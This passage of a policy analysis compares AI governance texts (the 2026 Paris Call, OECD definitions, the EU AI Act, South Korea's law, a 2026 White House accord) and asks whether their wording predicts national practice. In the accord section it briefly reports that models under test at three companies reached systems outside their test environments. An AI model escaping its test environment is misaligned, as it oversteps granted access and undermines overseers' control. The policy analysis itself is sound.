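Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, France secured agreement on a smaller declaration outside the summit series. The Élysée's version is titled *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls the same text a declaration. The signatories are nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. None of the four summits had arranged for companies and governments to sign the same document.

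The phrase "loss of control" appears in the document, though it had not appeared in any of the summit texts. Developers also commit to having "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop any model operations "within their control", and this covers models that are still in training or that only the company's own staff use. This commitment is clearly stronger than the OECD's 2024 override clause because developers have to provide the mechanisms and the qualifier is narrow. "Within their control" does exclude models that anyone can download, since a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

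Developers commit without qualification to disclose known risks, but their commitment to support outside evaluation is weaker. It applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently allows no outside evaluation could argue that this is its existing practice. Elsewhere, the signatories jointly commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but these are the standards of national authorities, and a country may not have any.

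Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had asked for mandatory testing in September but accepted weaker wording in November. The compromise brought in Britain, France and Japan, along with several of the companies that would have to do the testing. It may have been worthwhile, though the United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI have still not joined.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is weak, which is hard to dispute. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to protect whistle-blowers, and both commitments are useful and new to these texts. But on incidents they agreed mainly to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration has no thresholds and no equivalent of the companies' promise in Seoul to withhold a model they cannot make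 safe. It cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but includes no assessment of who has kept them. Mistral signed again, although it had missed the Seoul deadline and still had no framework on METR's list.

The signatories set no date for a review. The next summit in the main series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), and the November declaration does not mention it.

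## Do countries carry the shared wording into their own rules?

Legislators have copied the OECD's definition of an AI system into binding law almost word for word, but they have adapted the principles much more freely. New laws in Europe and South Korea include human oversight and accountability, but in the legislators' own wording and mostly for a narrower range of systems than the OECD intended.

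### One definition in four texts

The OECD published a marked-up copy of its November 2023 edit, which shows the old and new definitions together. Two binding texts followed in 2024: the EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, and the Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights.

| Part of the definition | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
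|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | As in OECD 2023 | As in OECD 2023 |
| What the system does | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As in OECD 2023 | As in OECD 2023 |
| Kinds of output | No mention of content | Adds "content" | As in OECD 2023 | As in OECD 2023 |
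| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As in OECD 2023 | "may influence" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", in a second sentence | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy", in a second sentence | The 2019 phrase, moved into the main clause | As in OECD 2023 |
| Learning after release | Nothing | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | As in OECD 2023 |

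The convention's wording is almost identical to the OECD's. The change from "can" to "may" has no obvious effect, and the French version uses "peuvent", which covers both. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the convention (2024), the drafters borrowed the wording deliberately because they thought the OECD's work was good and wanted governments to use the same terms.

The EU altered more of the wording. In 2023 the OECD dropped "operate with varying levels" because it might suggest a single system whose autonomy changes over time. EU legislators kept the phrase and moved it into the main clause, where it works as a condition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) tre... treats some autonomy as necessary, so software that works only under full manual control is not an AI system. The condition excludes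 very little, because a system qualifies if it can produce an output that no human controlled or exactly specified.

In its 2024 report to ministers, the OECD wrote that both the Act and the convention had adopted its updated definition, which is fair apart from the phrase on autonomy. The adopted convention does not define an AI system's lifecycle, although the OECD also wrote that it uses the OECD's revised definition. The drafters left the definition out on purpose and instead listed eight sample activities, from planning to retirement, in the explanatory report.

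### What a word does to coverage

The EU's AI Act defines AI systems as ones that "may exhibit adaptiveness". Because of the word "may", the European Commission treats learning after release as optional. If the definition used "exhibit" instead, the Act would not cover a hospital's diagnostic model that stopped learning when the developer released it.

Other changes mainly ruled out arguments that a system fell outside the definition. Under the 2019 wording, a chatbot company could have claimed that its model learned some of its objectives in training, so they were not "human-defined". The OECD considers "content" to be technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so the old text arguably covered text and images already.

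The word "infers" has the largest effect. Suppose a welfare office uses software that refuses anyone whose income is above a fixed limit. The software runs on a machine and makes decisions for an objective that people defined, so it arguably met the 2019 definition. A recital in the AI Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Act would therefore not protect the person refused support, even if the rule was badly written.

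Under the Commission's guidelines, an early expert system for medical diagnosis counts as AI even though it learned nothing from data, because it reasons from knowledge that doctors supplied. A traditional chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules does not count, and neither does a machine-learning model that speeds up the cloud calculations in a weather forecast.

Lending is a difficult case. Many banks have long scored applicants with logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of an outcome such as a missed payment. In its guidelines, the Commission excludes systems that improve or approximate established optimisation methods, and gives "linear or logistic regression" as examples. It accepts that these models can infer but says they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats many years of use as a sign of this. A bank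 could therefore argue that its scorecard is exempt. The exemption is probably best read as covering technical work such as allocating satellite bandwidth, not ranking people, but the guidelines do not settle this. They are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

This reading may also conflict with the convention, which the EU has signed. According to the convention's explanatory report, parties may specify the shared definition further in their own law, but "without limiting its scope". A critic could say the Commission limits that scope if it excludes systems that it admits can infer. The point is arguable at best, because the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Still, two bodies can adopt the same word and apply it to different systems.

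### Who copied whom?

The match between the OECD and EU definitions does not prove that the EU followed the OECD. The OECD called its 2023 update a "timely occasion" to align with work under way in the EU and Japan. It made the change before finishing its wider review of the principles, while EU negotiators were still working on the Act. Some of the wording may therefore have come from the processes that later adopted it. The convention is a clearer case of borrowing because its drafters named their source.

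Some laws still use older wording. The US Congress copied the 2019 definition almost word for word into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, including "human-defined objectives" and "real or virtual environments". A legislature that copies a definition has to amend the law to keep up with later revisions.

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, thirteen months after the OECD updated its definition, but the Act's definition also looks closer to the 2019 version. Chambers and Partners' *A New Era for AI*, a legal guide, paraphrases it as covering systems whose predictions, recommendations or decisions affect "real or virtual environments", with no mention of content. The original text is Korean, so the word "real" may be the translator's choice. The missing "content" matters less than it would elsewhere, because the Act has separate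 obligations for generative AI.

Korea also added a comparison with people that the OECD definition does not make. According to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, the Act defines AI as the electronic implementation of "human intellectual abilities", such as learning, reasoning and judgment. A company whose software balances a power grid in a way no human operator could might argue that it does not implement a human ability. The argument is not strong, since the software presumably reasons or learns in some sense, but nobody could make it under the OECD text.

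Countries can easily adopt shared definitions. A definition imposes no duty by itself, so a government gives up little by accepting someone else's, and companies that sell in many countries prefer a single meaning of "AI system". When American states copy from one another, they also copy mostly definitions.

### From "should" to "shall"

The table compares the OECD's revised principles on oversight and accountability with three binding texts. The convention binds only governments that ratify it.

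| Feature | OECD principles, 2024 | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-bearer | AI actors | Providers and deployers | AI business operators | Governments |
| Verb | "should" | "shall" | "must" in English summaries | "shall adopt or maintain measures" |
| Systems covered | Any AI system | High-risk systems | High-impact systems | Systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
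| Human oversight | One example of a safeguard | A design requirement, and a duty to appoint competent people | Human management and supervision | "Oversight", not specifically by humans |
| Accountability | For proper functioning and for following the other principles | Technical documentation, checks before sale and monitoring afterwards | Records of the steps taken on safety | For harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

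The EU made the clearest move from "should" to "shall" by splitting the OECD's "AI actors" into separate roles. Under Article 3 of its AI Act, a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses the system under its own authority. Under the OECD's override clause, a hospital and the supplier of its patient-ranking software can each say that the other should have provided a way to stop it. The Act gives each of them a specific duty. The provider must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14), and the hospital must assign that oversight to staff with the competence, training and authority to do it (Article 26). Those staff must be able to override a ranking or stop the system, though still only "as appropriate and proportionate".

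The EU narrowed the scope in return. The European Commission says that "the vast majority of systems" will face no requirements under the Act. The OECD's "should" applies to every AI system, while the EU's "shall" on human oversight applies only to a listed minority, such as recruitment software. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who clones a neighbour's voice at home is an AI actor in the OECD's sense but not a deployer.

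The Act also defines terms that the international texts leave open. The G7 asked developers to report incidents but did not define the term. Under the Act, a "serious incident" includes a death, serious damage to someone's health and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Some similar phrases have sources other than the AI principles. The OECD refers to "foreseeable use or misuse" and the EU to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the EU had already defined its phrase in its 2006 machinery safety rules.

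In South Korea, the duty falls on businesses that provide high-impact AI or products that use it. Under the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the high-impact areas include the assessment of school pupils, and the government can add others by presidential decree. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists duties that include a plan for managing risk, measures to protect users, and "human management and supervision".

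English summaries of that last duty differ on whether it requires human "intervention" or "management". Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes "a mechanism for human intervention and supervision". "Intervention" suggests that somebody can step in and change a result, while a company might claim to provide "management" by having a senior employee review the system every few months. Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* also uses "management", so Cooley's version is probably the freer translation.

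The Korean duties are also qualified. Businesses must plan how to explain results, including the main criteria behind them, but only as far as is technically feasible. This limit resembles the OECD's "where feasible and useful", though there is no evidence that Korea took it from there. Businesses need only "make efforts" to assess effects on fundamental rights in advance, so a company that tried but did a poor job would be hard to fault. The binding law is firmer in requiring a person in charge than in requiring this assessment.

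According to Cooley, Korea's draft decree applies extra safety duties to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The OECD principles contain no such threshold.

### When "shall" leaves room for "should"

The convention uses firm wording, but the duty now falls on governments. Each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" so that suitable oversight requirements are in place. That sentence places no direct duty on the person running the AI system, and what a company has to do depends on what its government decides.

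Governments have a lot of freedom in how they carry out the convention. "Maintain" means that a country can rely on laws it already has. According to the Council of Europe, the measures may also be guidance, circulars or other steps without legal force, and "oversight" can consist of ethical guidelines or education programmes. For private companies that are not acting for the state, a government may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", including voluntary ones, but it must declare which it has chosen. In theory, a government could meet a binding duty by asking companies to follow a voluntary code, which would give a job applicant about as much protection as the OECD principles did.

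The article on oversight does not mention human oversight. The explanatory report says only that parties are "encouraged" to ensure effective oversight, "including human oversight". A footnote links this to human determination, the OECD's term before its 2024 revision, and human agency, its term afterwards. The drafters evidently knew the shared wording and kept it out of the binding sentence.

The convention still has strengths. Its accountability article requires governments to ensure responsibility for harm to human rights, which the explanatory report says could include civil and criminal liability and procedures for contesting decisions. Parties must also set up effective mechanisms to oversee compliance. Adhering to the OECD principles commits a country to neither. The convention's flexible wording also lets countries with very different legal systems join, and many already have discrimination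 and privacy laws that apply to AI. But not every "shall" in the treaty creates a stronger obligation than "should" would.

Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. The EU and South Korea are therefore poor examples of what a typical government has done with the principles.

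### What 850 initiatives can prove

The usual source for a wider picture is the OECD's 2024 report, which covers 850 initiatives from 46 adherents and the EU. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017. By January 2024, 41 adherents had one and three more were writing theirs.

Governments report their own initiatives, so these figures measure reported activity and are weak evidence that the principles caused it. The OECD sorts the policies by principle, but a policy can match a principle that did not influence it. For example, a government may fund AI research to create jobs.

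Some of the examples in the report predate the principles, so the principles could not have caused them. Under transparency, the OECD lists a French law on algorithms in government and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, both from 2016, three years before the Recommendation. These laws are relevant to how well people are protected, but they do not implement the Recommendation.

The report also counts plans as progress. It cites one Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, under four of the ten principles, and the bill later lapsed without becoming law.

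The OECD report lists more than 300 initiatives for inclusive growth, about 290 for research, 400 for data and computing, and over 200 for skills. These add up to more than the overall total of 850, so some initiatives must count under several principles. For human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, the report gives examples but no totals. It says governments had issued "primarily non-binding guidelines or initiatives" on human rights. Most of the initiatives the OECD could count promote AI rather than control it.

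The database now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and governments do not write every entry. The OECD's entry for the Korean law, *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists an OECD analyst as the person who added it on 1 July 2026, eighteen months after the National Assembly passed the law. Entries by analysts should make the record less dependent on what governments choose to report, but a rise in the number of entries may partly reflect older policies being added late.

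Better evidence of influence comes from governments that name the principles as a source. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies draw on them. Britain based its cross-sector principles for regulators on the OECD's, Israel drew on them for a draft policy paper, and Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for public bodies. Governments have some incentive to flatter the OECD when it asks, but outsiders can check whether a published policy names the principles. Nearly all these documents are strategies or guidelines, so governments have mainly carried the principles from one non-binding text into another.

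UNESCO's readiness assessments examine whether a country has the laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure to apply UNESCO's Recommendation, so they can reveal gaps that a list of initiatives would not show. An assessment might show, for example, that a country has an AI strategy but no regulator able to inspect a system. The assessments do not measure compliance, and UNESCO offers help with them only to "interested" states. The countries assessed are therefore likely to be the more willing ones, and their results cannot be generalized to all UNESCO members.

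When the OECD questioned adherent governments in December 2023, they said their main difficulty was turning broad principles into practical measures. They also mentioned a lack of technical knowledge and money. Some asked for detailed guidelines, and several wanted technical standards and certification. Several said the principles may not be enough to deal with AI's risks without regulation.

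## Do changes in wording predict differences in national practice?

The evidence so far suggests that changes in wording mostly do not predict differences in national practice. Where the dates are known, governments have usually changed policy at home first and accepted matching international wording later. However, this evidence comes from only a handful of governments. No well-known study appears to have tested the question for AI principles, although a lesser-known one may exist.

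To show that wording predicts practice, the evidence has to meet three conditions. The wording has to change before practice does. Practice then has to move in the matching direction, so a firmer clause on testing should lead to more testing and not just to more AI policy. Finally, the change in practice has to be more common among governments that accepted the new wording than among those that accepted different wording. If six of ten signatories require outside testing within three years, but six of ten non-signatories do too, the clause does not predict which governments require it.

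A government's signature on a set of AI principles could help predict what it will do next, even if it would have done the same without signing. But the signature can't predict actions the government has already taken.

*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) is the closest study for AI. It draws on 100 documents and websites from 2016 to 2022 and counts 521 mentions of principles such as fairness and transparency in 29 countries. It also counts 121 attempts to put principles into practice, of which only 20 were laws or regulations. The counts suggest that stating principles often is a poor guide to legislation, though they do not show whether a country's principles came before its laws. The United States accounted for 167 of the mentions, more than three times as many as Britain, but has no general AI law. However, some of the principles counted as American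 came from private bodies such as the engineers' association IEEE, so the count only roughly measures what the government said.

### Do agreements constrain governments or select them?

Political scientists have argued over the same problem for treaties. One of their best-known exchanges is about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a country promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as a factory's purchase of dollars to pay for imported parts. Members can choose when to accept this duty. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable countries that had not.

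Five years later, von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the promise itself changed what countries did. In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26% of their yearly observations and non-signatories in 76% of theirs. But the share of future signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. Once other measured factors were held constant, countries about to sign behaved much like countries that had already signed.

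The IMF's procedure helps to explain this. Its staff urged members to drop their restrictions and then, usually, to sign, so the signatories were countries that had already shown they could comply. Von Stein compares this to testing a drug by letting people decide for themselves whether to take it. She concludes that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accepted that countries do not sign at random, but argued that a treaty can both attract willing governments and hold them to their promise later, when a crisis gives them a reason to break it. They added that a government may bring its policy into line with a treaty because it intends to sign, so some of the change before signing would be an effect of the treaty.

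For each country that signed, they then looked for one that did not sign but had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and was similar in income, trade and other respects. They found matches for 42 to 47 of 66 signatories. In the year after signing, the matched signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than their matches. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the true effect could have been slight or very large.

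Neither side settled the matter. Matching adjusts only for measured differences, and here it left out about a third of the signatories. In one matched sample, the remaining signatories' restrictions had fallen only from 70.5% to 65.9% in the years before signing, which suggests that matching had removed many of the countries behind von Stein's argument. But Simmons and Hopkins note that von Stein's own method still implies an effect of about 13 points, so von Stein's phrase "little constraining power" was probably too strong. They also show that choices such as how to control for time explain much of the gap between the two estimates.

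The AI texts are a much less promising case than Article VIII, which is binding, cannot be formally renounced and comes with a yearly record of who complied. Simmons and Hopkins's argument also depends on governments having to win political support before they ratify a treaty and risking their reputations if they break it. Signing a summit declaration takes almost no political support and carries almost no reputational risk, so reluctant governments can sign along with willing ones, and none of them has much reason to change afterwards. If so, readers can learn little from the list of endorsers about who was already willing, and the text does little to constrain those who signed.

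Governments also choose what kind of agreement to join. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, use evidence from environmental agreements to argue that democratic leaders are warier of more legally binding treaties because they expect trouble at home if they break a promise. The AI principles may have attracted so many democracies partly because they are not legally binding. A study that compared only the signatories of non-binding agreements would not account for that choice.

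### Which came first?

For each government, the table pairs a text it accepted or refused with the closest policy at home. It dates laws from their first proposal where possible, because a government's intentions are usually public long before a law takes effect.

| Government | International text | Closest policy at home | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed Bletchley, November 2023 | Company commitments and an executive order, July to October 2023 | Policy |
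| United States | Refused Paris, February 2025 | Order removing "barriers" to AI, January 2025 | Policy |
| United States | Endorsed New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary accord with companies, September 2026 | Wording |
| United Kingdom | Endorsed Bletchley, November 2023 | Plan for a safety institute, October 2023 | Policy |
| United Kingdom | Refused Paris, 11 February 2025 | New name for the institute, 14 February 2025 | Wording, by three days |
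| EU | Endorsed Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Act, proposed April 2021 | Policy |
| EU | Endorsed New Delhi, February 2026 | Delay to the AI Act, proposed November 2025 | Policy |
| Japan | Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | Guidelines for business, April 2024 | Wording |
| South Korea | Endorsed Seoul, May 2024 | Safety institute, November 2024 | Wording |
| South Korea | Endorsed Seoul, May 2024 | AI Basic Act, passed December 2024 after years of earlier bills | Policy |
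| China | Joined UNESCO's consensus, November 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms, drafted August 2021 | Policy |
| China | Endorsed Bletchley, November 2023 | Rules on generative AI, July 2023 | Policy |

Policy came first in eight of the twelve pairs. Choosing the pairs took some judgement, and a different selection could shift the count by two or three, so the individual cases matter more than the total.

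### The United States: two orders and an accord

The Biden administration adopted a safety policy before a matching international text existed. In 2023 it obtained voluntary commitments from 15 American companies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). It then built on them with an executive order, which President Biden signed on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, whereas the Bletchley Declaration only encouraged developers to be open.

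President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* entry now marks it as defunct. Its replacement, on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI, appeared in the Federal Register on 31 January. The United States refused to sign the Paris Statement eleven days later, which confirmed a change of policy the government had already published.

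The refusal also seemed to predict fairly well what the administration would do over the next year and a half. In June 2025, the administration removed "safety" from the name of its testing institute. In July it published an AI Action Plan, which covered security more than safety. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists export controls, protection of intellectual property and national security screening among the plan's main tools.

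Then, on 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, during training as well as after release.
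- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Every item names a duty-bearer, which most of the international clauses do not. Nothing in the refusal of the Paris Statement suggested this. In the same month, the United States had hosted the G20 ministers, who left human oversight out of their statement and mentioned safety once. Anyone forecasting American policy from the Chapel Hill text would have expected less attention to safety and been wrong within weeks.

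Before the accord, in February 2026, the United States had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", and the accord is such a measure. But the administration already preferred voluntary measures, and the declaration does not require companies to test a model or hire an auditor. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) offers a more direct explanation, presenting the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. Mascellino notes that three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment, and the accord asks companies to prevent this.

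The accord also resembles the promises Biden obtained from companies in 2023, which included testing by outside experts before release. The two administrations took nearly opposite positions on international safety wording, but both turned to voluntary promises from much the same companies. The larger domestic change was the end of mandatory reporting of test results, which the accord does not restore.

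It is too early to count the accord as a change in practice, because the companies agreed to dates only on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company should have an internal team, an external auditor and a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before there is any standard to audit against. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish. The loosest wording in the announcement concerns board review. The White House said companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

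The accord has slightly stronger follow-up than a summit declaration. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that a government task force oversees the accord and adopted its charter in October. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it creates no regulatory requirement. It says that laws may eventually make sense, which leaves that decision to a later government.

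### What the renamed institutes still do

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own during the summit. Both governments have since dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the government refused to sign the Paris Statement. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

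Three days is too short for the refusal to have led to the new name. Officials must have prepared both at about the same time, and both reflect the same preference, since Britain had complained that the Paris text did too little on national security. The wording did come first, but this is better evidence that the two had a common cause than that wording predicts practice.

It is also doubtful that practice changed much. The British government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. The institute was already working on most of these risks. Loss of control also remained a concern. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", according to a comment published by RUSI soon after the Paris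 summit. In July 2025 the renamed institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend. Counting official names would therefore have suggested a retreat from safety in a year when the institute expanded some of its safety research.

The American change went further, because "standards and innovation" describes a different purpose and the government presented it as a break with heavy regulation. But the centre kept the job of evaluating advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. In both countries, the staff, their access to models and the tests they run would be better measures of practice than the institutions' names.

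British legislation changed little around the time of these texts. The government set out non-binding principles for existing regulators in March 2023, eight months before Bletchley. The next government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill by the time it turned down the Paris Statement. Britain then endorsed the much weaker New Delhi text, did not join the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, and signed the voluntary Paris declaration in November. It has preferred voluntary arrangements with developers fairly steadily, even though the texts it signed varied in firmness.

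### The EU's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators later added a chapter on general-purpose models. By the time of the Bletchley summit, the EU was close to finishing a law far more demanding than anything the summit would produce. The EU later delayed its timetable, which is more interesting because it happened at about the time that wording on safety was disappearing from the summit texts.

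| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions, including some social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
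| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | December 2026 |

The delay had practical causes that predate the Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) texts. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European bodies in May 2023 for technical standards that companies could follow to show they complied. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

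The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, three months before the New Delhi summit. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the final regulation was published on 24 July and took effect three days later. That was less than a week before the original date for high-risk systems. The research service's timeline dates the regulation's adoption by Parliament and the Council to 29 May, which cannot be right if Parliament voted in June. An error of a few weeks can reverse the order of events in a test that depends on dates.

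The New Delhi declaration therefore cannot have predicted the delay, because the Commission had already proposed it. The Paris Statement could have, at least on timing, since it came nine months before the proposal, and it contained little about risk. The missing standards explain the delay more directly, but probably not fully, because the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* statement on the final vote called the amendment a decisive step towards a "more competitive European Union". Similar worries about growth seem to have influenced both the summits and the EU, which again suggests a common cause.

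The content of the law also did not follow the declarations very far. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels mainly gained time. Raposo wanted deeper cuts and so has some reason to play down the ones that were made. But the European Commission's *AI Act* page supports part of the complaint, since the Act now prohibits nine practices, up from eight. Sixteen more months without the duties on recruitment software is still a real loss for a rejected job applicant, even if the duties survive.

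The wording of a declaration does not always predict enforcement. In February 2026 the EU endorsed a declaration that mentions neither risk nor safety. On 2 August it began enforcing rules that require providers of the most advanced models to address several dangers, including loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission can now demand access to those models. The unit that evaluates them has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). How much that unit can examine will probably affect developers more than the wording of any summit text.

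### Same words, different rules in Asia

Japan and South Korea accepted most of the same texts, but only South Korea's AI law includes fines. Both countries adhere to the OECD principles, accepted the G20 annex, and endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi declarations. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places duties on businesses and sets fines for some breaches, although the government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year. Under Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with the government but face no fines. The wording both countries accepted would not have predicted which one would choose penalties.

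Japan and South Korea also provide the best evidence that wording predicts practice. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders supported a network of AI safety institutes, and South Korea opened one that November, as the wording would predict. But Japan had opened its own institute in February, before the Seoul text existed, so governments were already setting up institutes. As host, South Korea also had an extra reason to show progress.

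Japan's guidelines for business are a closer match. They appeared in April 2024, six months after the G7's Hiroshima Code, and incorporate its principles for developers of advanced systems. But Japan led the work on the Code while it held the G7 presidency, so the similarity partly reflects the same government's influence on both texts. The guidelines are also voluntary, like the Code, so they show only that wording can pass from one non-binding text to another.

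Work on South Korea's law began before the Seoul Declaration. A parliamentary subcommittee approved an earlier version in February 2023, before any of the summits, and the National Assembly passed the law seven months after the country hosted one. The summit may have added some urgency, but the law's general direction was clear well before it.

China's record fits the international texts even less well. It published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, three months before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation, and issued binding rules on generative AI in July 2023, before Bletchley. It joined neither government text in Seoul but kept adding rules, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content. The G7 had asked developers for something similar in the Hiroshima Code. China had no part in the Code, but the EU, which helped write it, began to enforce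 its own labelling rules only in August 2026. A government can have stricter rules than the signatories of an international text for its own reasons, which in China's case include control over what people can publish.

All these governments, and India, endorse the same 2019 G20 principles. The EU has a general AI law, and China has binding rules on particular uses. The United States relies heavily on promises from companies at the federal level, and India issued guidelines in November 2025 instead of a general law. The G20 wording therefore cannot predict how a member will regulate. This comparison alone does not prove that changes in wording have no effect, because the wording was the same for every member.

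### A rise that no law caused

Even a well-planned test can go wrong if the researcher sorts national rules under the international principles, because rewording the principles then also changes how national practice is measured. When Giardini and Fritz re-sorted national requirements to follow the OECD's 2024 edits, accountability's share rose by 8 percentage points to 32%, although national law had not changed. Safety's share fell by 7 points. It fell by 19 in Canada, presumably because risk-related duties made up more of Canada's rules.

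A hypothetical country has 50 requirements, of which 12 (24%) count as accountability and four others, on risk management, count as safety. After the OECD's edit, those four also count as accountability, which now has 16 of the same 50 (32%). A chart would show accountability's share jumping immediately after the new wording appeared in May 2024, so the wording would seem to predict national rules almost perfectly.

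Giardini and Fritz explained what they had done, so careful readers of their analysis should not be misled. The risk is greater for someone who downloads and compares the shares for 2023 and 2025. Sticking to one version of the principles is safer, but it is safer still to record national rules without using the principles at all, by asking, for example, whether the law requires someone to be able to shut a system down.

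The comparison with other governments would also reveal this error, but only if it included governments that had not adopted the OECD's principles. Their figures would jump at the same time, even though they had never accepted the new wording.

### A test that could work

The 2024 revision of the OECD principles is a reasonable starting point, because it changed some clauses and not others. A study could compare the new clause on overriding or retiring dangerous systems with the unchanged clause on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Two people should grade the clauses on duty-bearer, verb, scope, qualifiers and follow-up before looking at any national law. Otherwise they may judge a clause to be strong because governments carried it out.

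The test would compare adherents with similar countries that never signed. There are about 48 adherents, but they include the EU and 24 of its members, which are all under the same AI Act. Counting these as one case leaves roughly two dozen cases. Governments that joined late, such as Saudi Arabia in 2025, are especially useful because the wording reached them at a different time.

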